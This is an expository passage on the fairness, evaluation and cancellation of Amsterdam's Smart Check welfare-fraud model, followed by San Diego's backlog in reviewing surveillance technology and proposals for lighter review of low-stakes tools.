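| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who merited no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. This conflict is mathematical. Let *p* be the share of a group that merits investigation, *t* the share of those cases the model catches, *d* the share of its flags that are wrong, and *f* the share of blameless people it flags. Then

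*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If two groups have the same *t* and *d* but a different *p*, their values of *f* must differ. The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others, so no adjustment could have made *t*, *d* and *f* all equal across the two groups. The values of *p* also came from the judgments of the city's investigators, who may have been biased.

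The city chose to equalize the second row, which spreads wrongful investigations evenly across groups. To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applicants who had not merited investigation. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. Afterward the rates were nearly equal, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

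### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right applications. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, the opposite of its first bias.

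One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations was a threshold that suited the training cases but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse considers the reversed bias harder to explain.

Some of that bias may have been chance. Suppose that, from equally large groups of women and men, the model wrongly flagged 66 women and 54 men. That is 22% more women than men, but a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Detecting a true gap of this size with 80% probability would take about 780 wrongly flagged people. Lighthouse describes the gap by nationality as substantial, so chance may be a weaker explanation there.

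The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model performed. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with. But the joint investigation describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model. If that happened, the city should have been able to publish a direct comparison.

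In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city council backed him in April 2024.

### Whether Smart Check failed

Smart Check failed as a product. The city had expected to save €2.4 million a year but reported no savings. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether that money could have paid for more staff to talk with residents. The Participation Council had warned of discrimination before the live pilot, so the city could have learned part of the lesson without spending the money.

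The pilot did much better as a trial, because the city stopped it after about 1,600 applications, whereas the childcare system had run for years. Half a million euros is also a modest price for learning that a tool doesn't work, if the alternative is to use it on everyone. But the pilot put real applicants at risk and still didn't answer the main question. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, and the evidence doesn't show that they were wrong.

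When Amsterdam stopped using the software, it also returned applicants to a process that had its own bias. The city's tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. For that reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. A fair rule would hold caseworkers and software to the same standard, which in Amsterdam would have meant trying to fix the old process as well.

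Smart Check passed the exit test because caseworkers could take over again. It had level-two authority, but an investigation can delay payments and cause distress, so calling the model advisory understates the effect of a flag. Smart Check failed on authorization, because the elected council had no vote before the pilot, and on need, because nobody had shown that a new screening method was what claimants or the city most needed.

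The register entry shows how easily expected gains can be mistaken for observed ones. In it, the city still uses the present tense to describe the model as better than staff at picking out the applications that deserve a closer look. The city wrote this before the pilot had reported results, and the same page now lists the algorithm as out of use.

### Accuracy, consistency and appeals

Smart Check performed well in tests but worse in use, partly because its test cases differed from ordinary applications. A single accuracy figure can also hide how a system behaves when it is given the same case twice.

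Suppose a model decides 97% of an office's old claims correctly when given each one once. A stricter test submits each claim five times and counts only those the model gets right every time.

The gap between the two scores depends on whether the model fails on the same claims each time. If it has a 97% chance of being right on every claim and its errors are independent, it will get all five tries right on only 86% of claims (0.97^5). If it always fails on the same 3% of claims, its score on the stricter test stays at 97%.

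A welfare office that buys an AI system should care whether the system's errors are inconsistent or systematic. If they are inconsistent, two families in the same situation can get different answers. Systematic errors hurt the same kind of family every time, but auditors who find one case can search the files for all the others. The office can check by resubmitting old claims with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents, and counting how often the decision changes.

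Appeals won't reveal most errors. Suppose an office makes 200,000 decisions a year and 2% of them, or 4,000, wrongly refuse someone. If one in five of the people wrongly refused appeals, the office hears from 800 of them and 3,200 errors go unchallenged. An office that counted only successful appeals would put its error rate at no more than 0.4%, when the true rate is 2%. Claimants who are ill or don't read the language well may be the least likely to appeal.

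A random audit gives a better estimate of the error rate. Rechecking 2,000 decisions would turn up about 40 errors, and the office could conclude that the true rate was probably between 1.4% and 2.6%. It would then know roughly how many people it had wronged, but not who most of them were. An audit can estimate human caseworkers' error rate in the same way, and if they get 5% of claims wrong, a system that gets 2% wrong would spare thousands of people from wrong decisions.

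### How to run a sound pilot

Comparing the software with caseworkers requires some applications that only caseworkers screen. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned each new application to the software or a caseworker for screening. Investigators would then judge the flagged applications and a random sample of unflagged ones, without knowing which method had screened them. They would need the unflagged sample to estimate how many errors each method missed.

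The city had already used a comparison group in a welfare experiment that ran from 2018 to 2022 and didn't involve AI. According to a factsheet by the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, researchers followed 812 welfare recipients in three groups: one got extra attention from staff, one directed its own search for work, and one served as a comparison. More people left welfare in the extra-attention group than in the comparison group. The researchers didn't interview 299 of the participants in the final round, which weakens the findings about how people were faring. Columbus's randomized trial of rides for pregnant women also suggests that cities can run such studies.

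Before the pilot starts, the city should publish what it will measure and what result would count as success. Otherwise it can look at many results afterward and report the best one. Testing for bias across many groups carries a similar risk. Lighthouse analyzed eight demographic divisions. If a perfectly fair model faced eight independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there would be a 34% chance that at least one falsely showed bias. The city can avoid much of this risk by naming the two or three comparisons that matter most and setting a stricter threshold for the others.

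The city should also set a numerical stopping rule in advance. For example, it might stop if, after 400 investigations in each group, the share that found nothing wrong is five percentage points higher for the model than for caseworkers. In Amsterdam the decision fell to one politician, who later said that other parties would have rightly criticized him for continuing. He may have made the right choice, but a rule would have guarded against stopping the pilot too early for political reasons, or too late.

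The evaluator should have no stake in the result. Privacy law prevents a city from simply handing over welfare files, so in Amsterdam, journalists from Lighthouse designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's work, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. A public auditor with legal access to the files could have checked the individual cases.

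Most early testing can be done without risk to anyone through a shadow run, in which the software scores real applications but nobody acts on the scores. Amsterdam's tests on past applications worked much like this. A longer shadow run could have gathered many more of the wrongly flagged cases that a reliable bias test needs, without investigating those applicants.

### San Diego's review backlog

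All this takes time, and critics can reasonably object that requiring it of every proposal would block useful services. San Diego provides good evidence for that objection. After the dispute over its streetlight cameras, the city adopted a surveillance ordinance in August 2022. The ordinance requires a department to write an impact report and a use policy for each technology, and to hold public meetings in every council district where it will operate. A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board then gives advice before the city council votes.

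San Diego's city council gave the city a year to review the surveillance technology it already owned. Wray (2023) reports in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* that staff found more than 300 technologies, and that none had completed the process by July 2023. A mayoral adviser calculated that the reviews would require about 2,700 community meetings across nine council districts. According to Government Technology, the list included emergency dispatch systems and the GPS devices that trash collectors use.

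The council unanimously moved the deadline to September 2026 because otherwise the city would probably have had to suspend tools it used every day. Even with the extension, the board needed to finish seven or eight reviews a month, StateScoop reported. The board also wanted to know more about suppliers before it gave advice, but under the rules, staff needed the council's approval before they could deal with suppliers.

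Mayor Todd Gloria said the city couldn't let the ordinance "grind our city operations to a halt", according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2024). In January 2024 the council amended it by six votes to two. The majority argued that the review covered uncontroversial tools such as key-card access to city buildings, Axios (2024) reported. But the changes also exempted police databases and fixed security cameras, which have much more to do with surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the changes "a stunning reversal" on its website.

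In April 2026, staff still expected the board to finish the remaining technologies, roughly 24 of them, by September. By July, they expected it only to start on them by September, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The drop from 300 technologies to 24 may be due as much to exemptions as to completed reviews.

Review seems to have done some good despite the backlog. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) says that after the board asked for stricter audits in April 2025, the police began auditing each technology every quarter and made officers enter a case number or similar identifier for every use. This is the department's account of its own progress, but requiring a case number does make an improper search easier to find.

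The ordinance was broad enough to cover trash trucks but missed a more important police agreement for Flock's Nova, a platform for combining police records. The board learned of the agreement from the press. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026), the city attorney told the board that the agreement was only a trial and not a surveillance technology. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reported that the board's chair then asked for a role in deciding what counts as surveillance. Review is easiest during a trial, because the city doesn't yet depend on the product.

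### Lighter review for low stakes

San Diego's trouble came largely from giving key cards the same review as license plate readers. A city could reserve full review for systems that track identifiable people or whose errors do lasting harm. If 30 of the 300 technologies needed full review, at nine meetings each, the city would hold 270 meetings instead of 2,700. Presenting several technologies at one meeting, as some council members suggested, would cut the number further.

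The rest could use a short form that states the purpose, the data collected, the measure used, what that measure leaves out, and how to switch the system off. Retiming traffic signals would qualify if the detectors only count vehicles, but not if the city replaced those detectors with cameras that read license plates, even though the lights would work the same way.

Departments have a reason to describe their own tools as harmless, so someone else should choose the form of review. The board could also pick a few short forms at random each year for a full check. The light approval should expire when a tool's purpose or capability changes. San Diego already has a version of this rule. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) explains that a new purpose or location needs a new council vote, and that departments have to report software updates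 that expand what a system can do.

Deadlines for the reviewers would help too. Under the ordinance, staff may go to the council if the board hasn't acted within 90 days. That keeps an overworked board from blocking a service by doing nothing, but a department could exploit the deadline by submitting thirty systems at once. A limit on submissions per month would prevent that.

Two systems that use similar data can need different oversight. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and urged it to drop Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a system would raise the same privacy questions, and the council would still have to approve its use of personal data. But its typical error would be an unnecessary letter, so the city could let it send letters without a caseworker checking each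 one.
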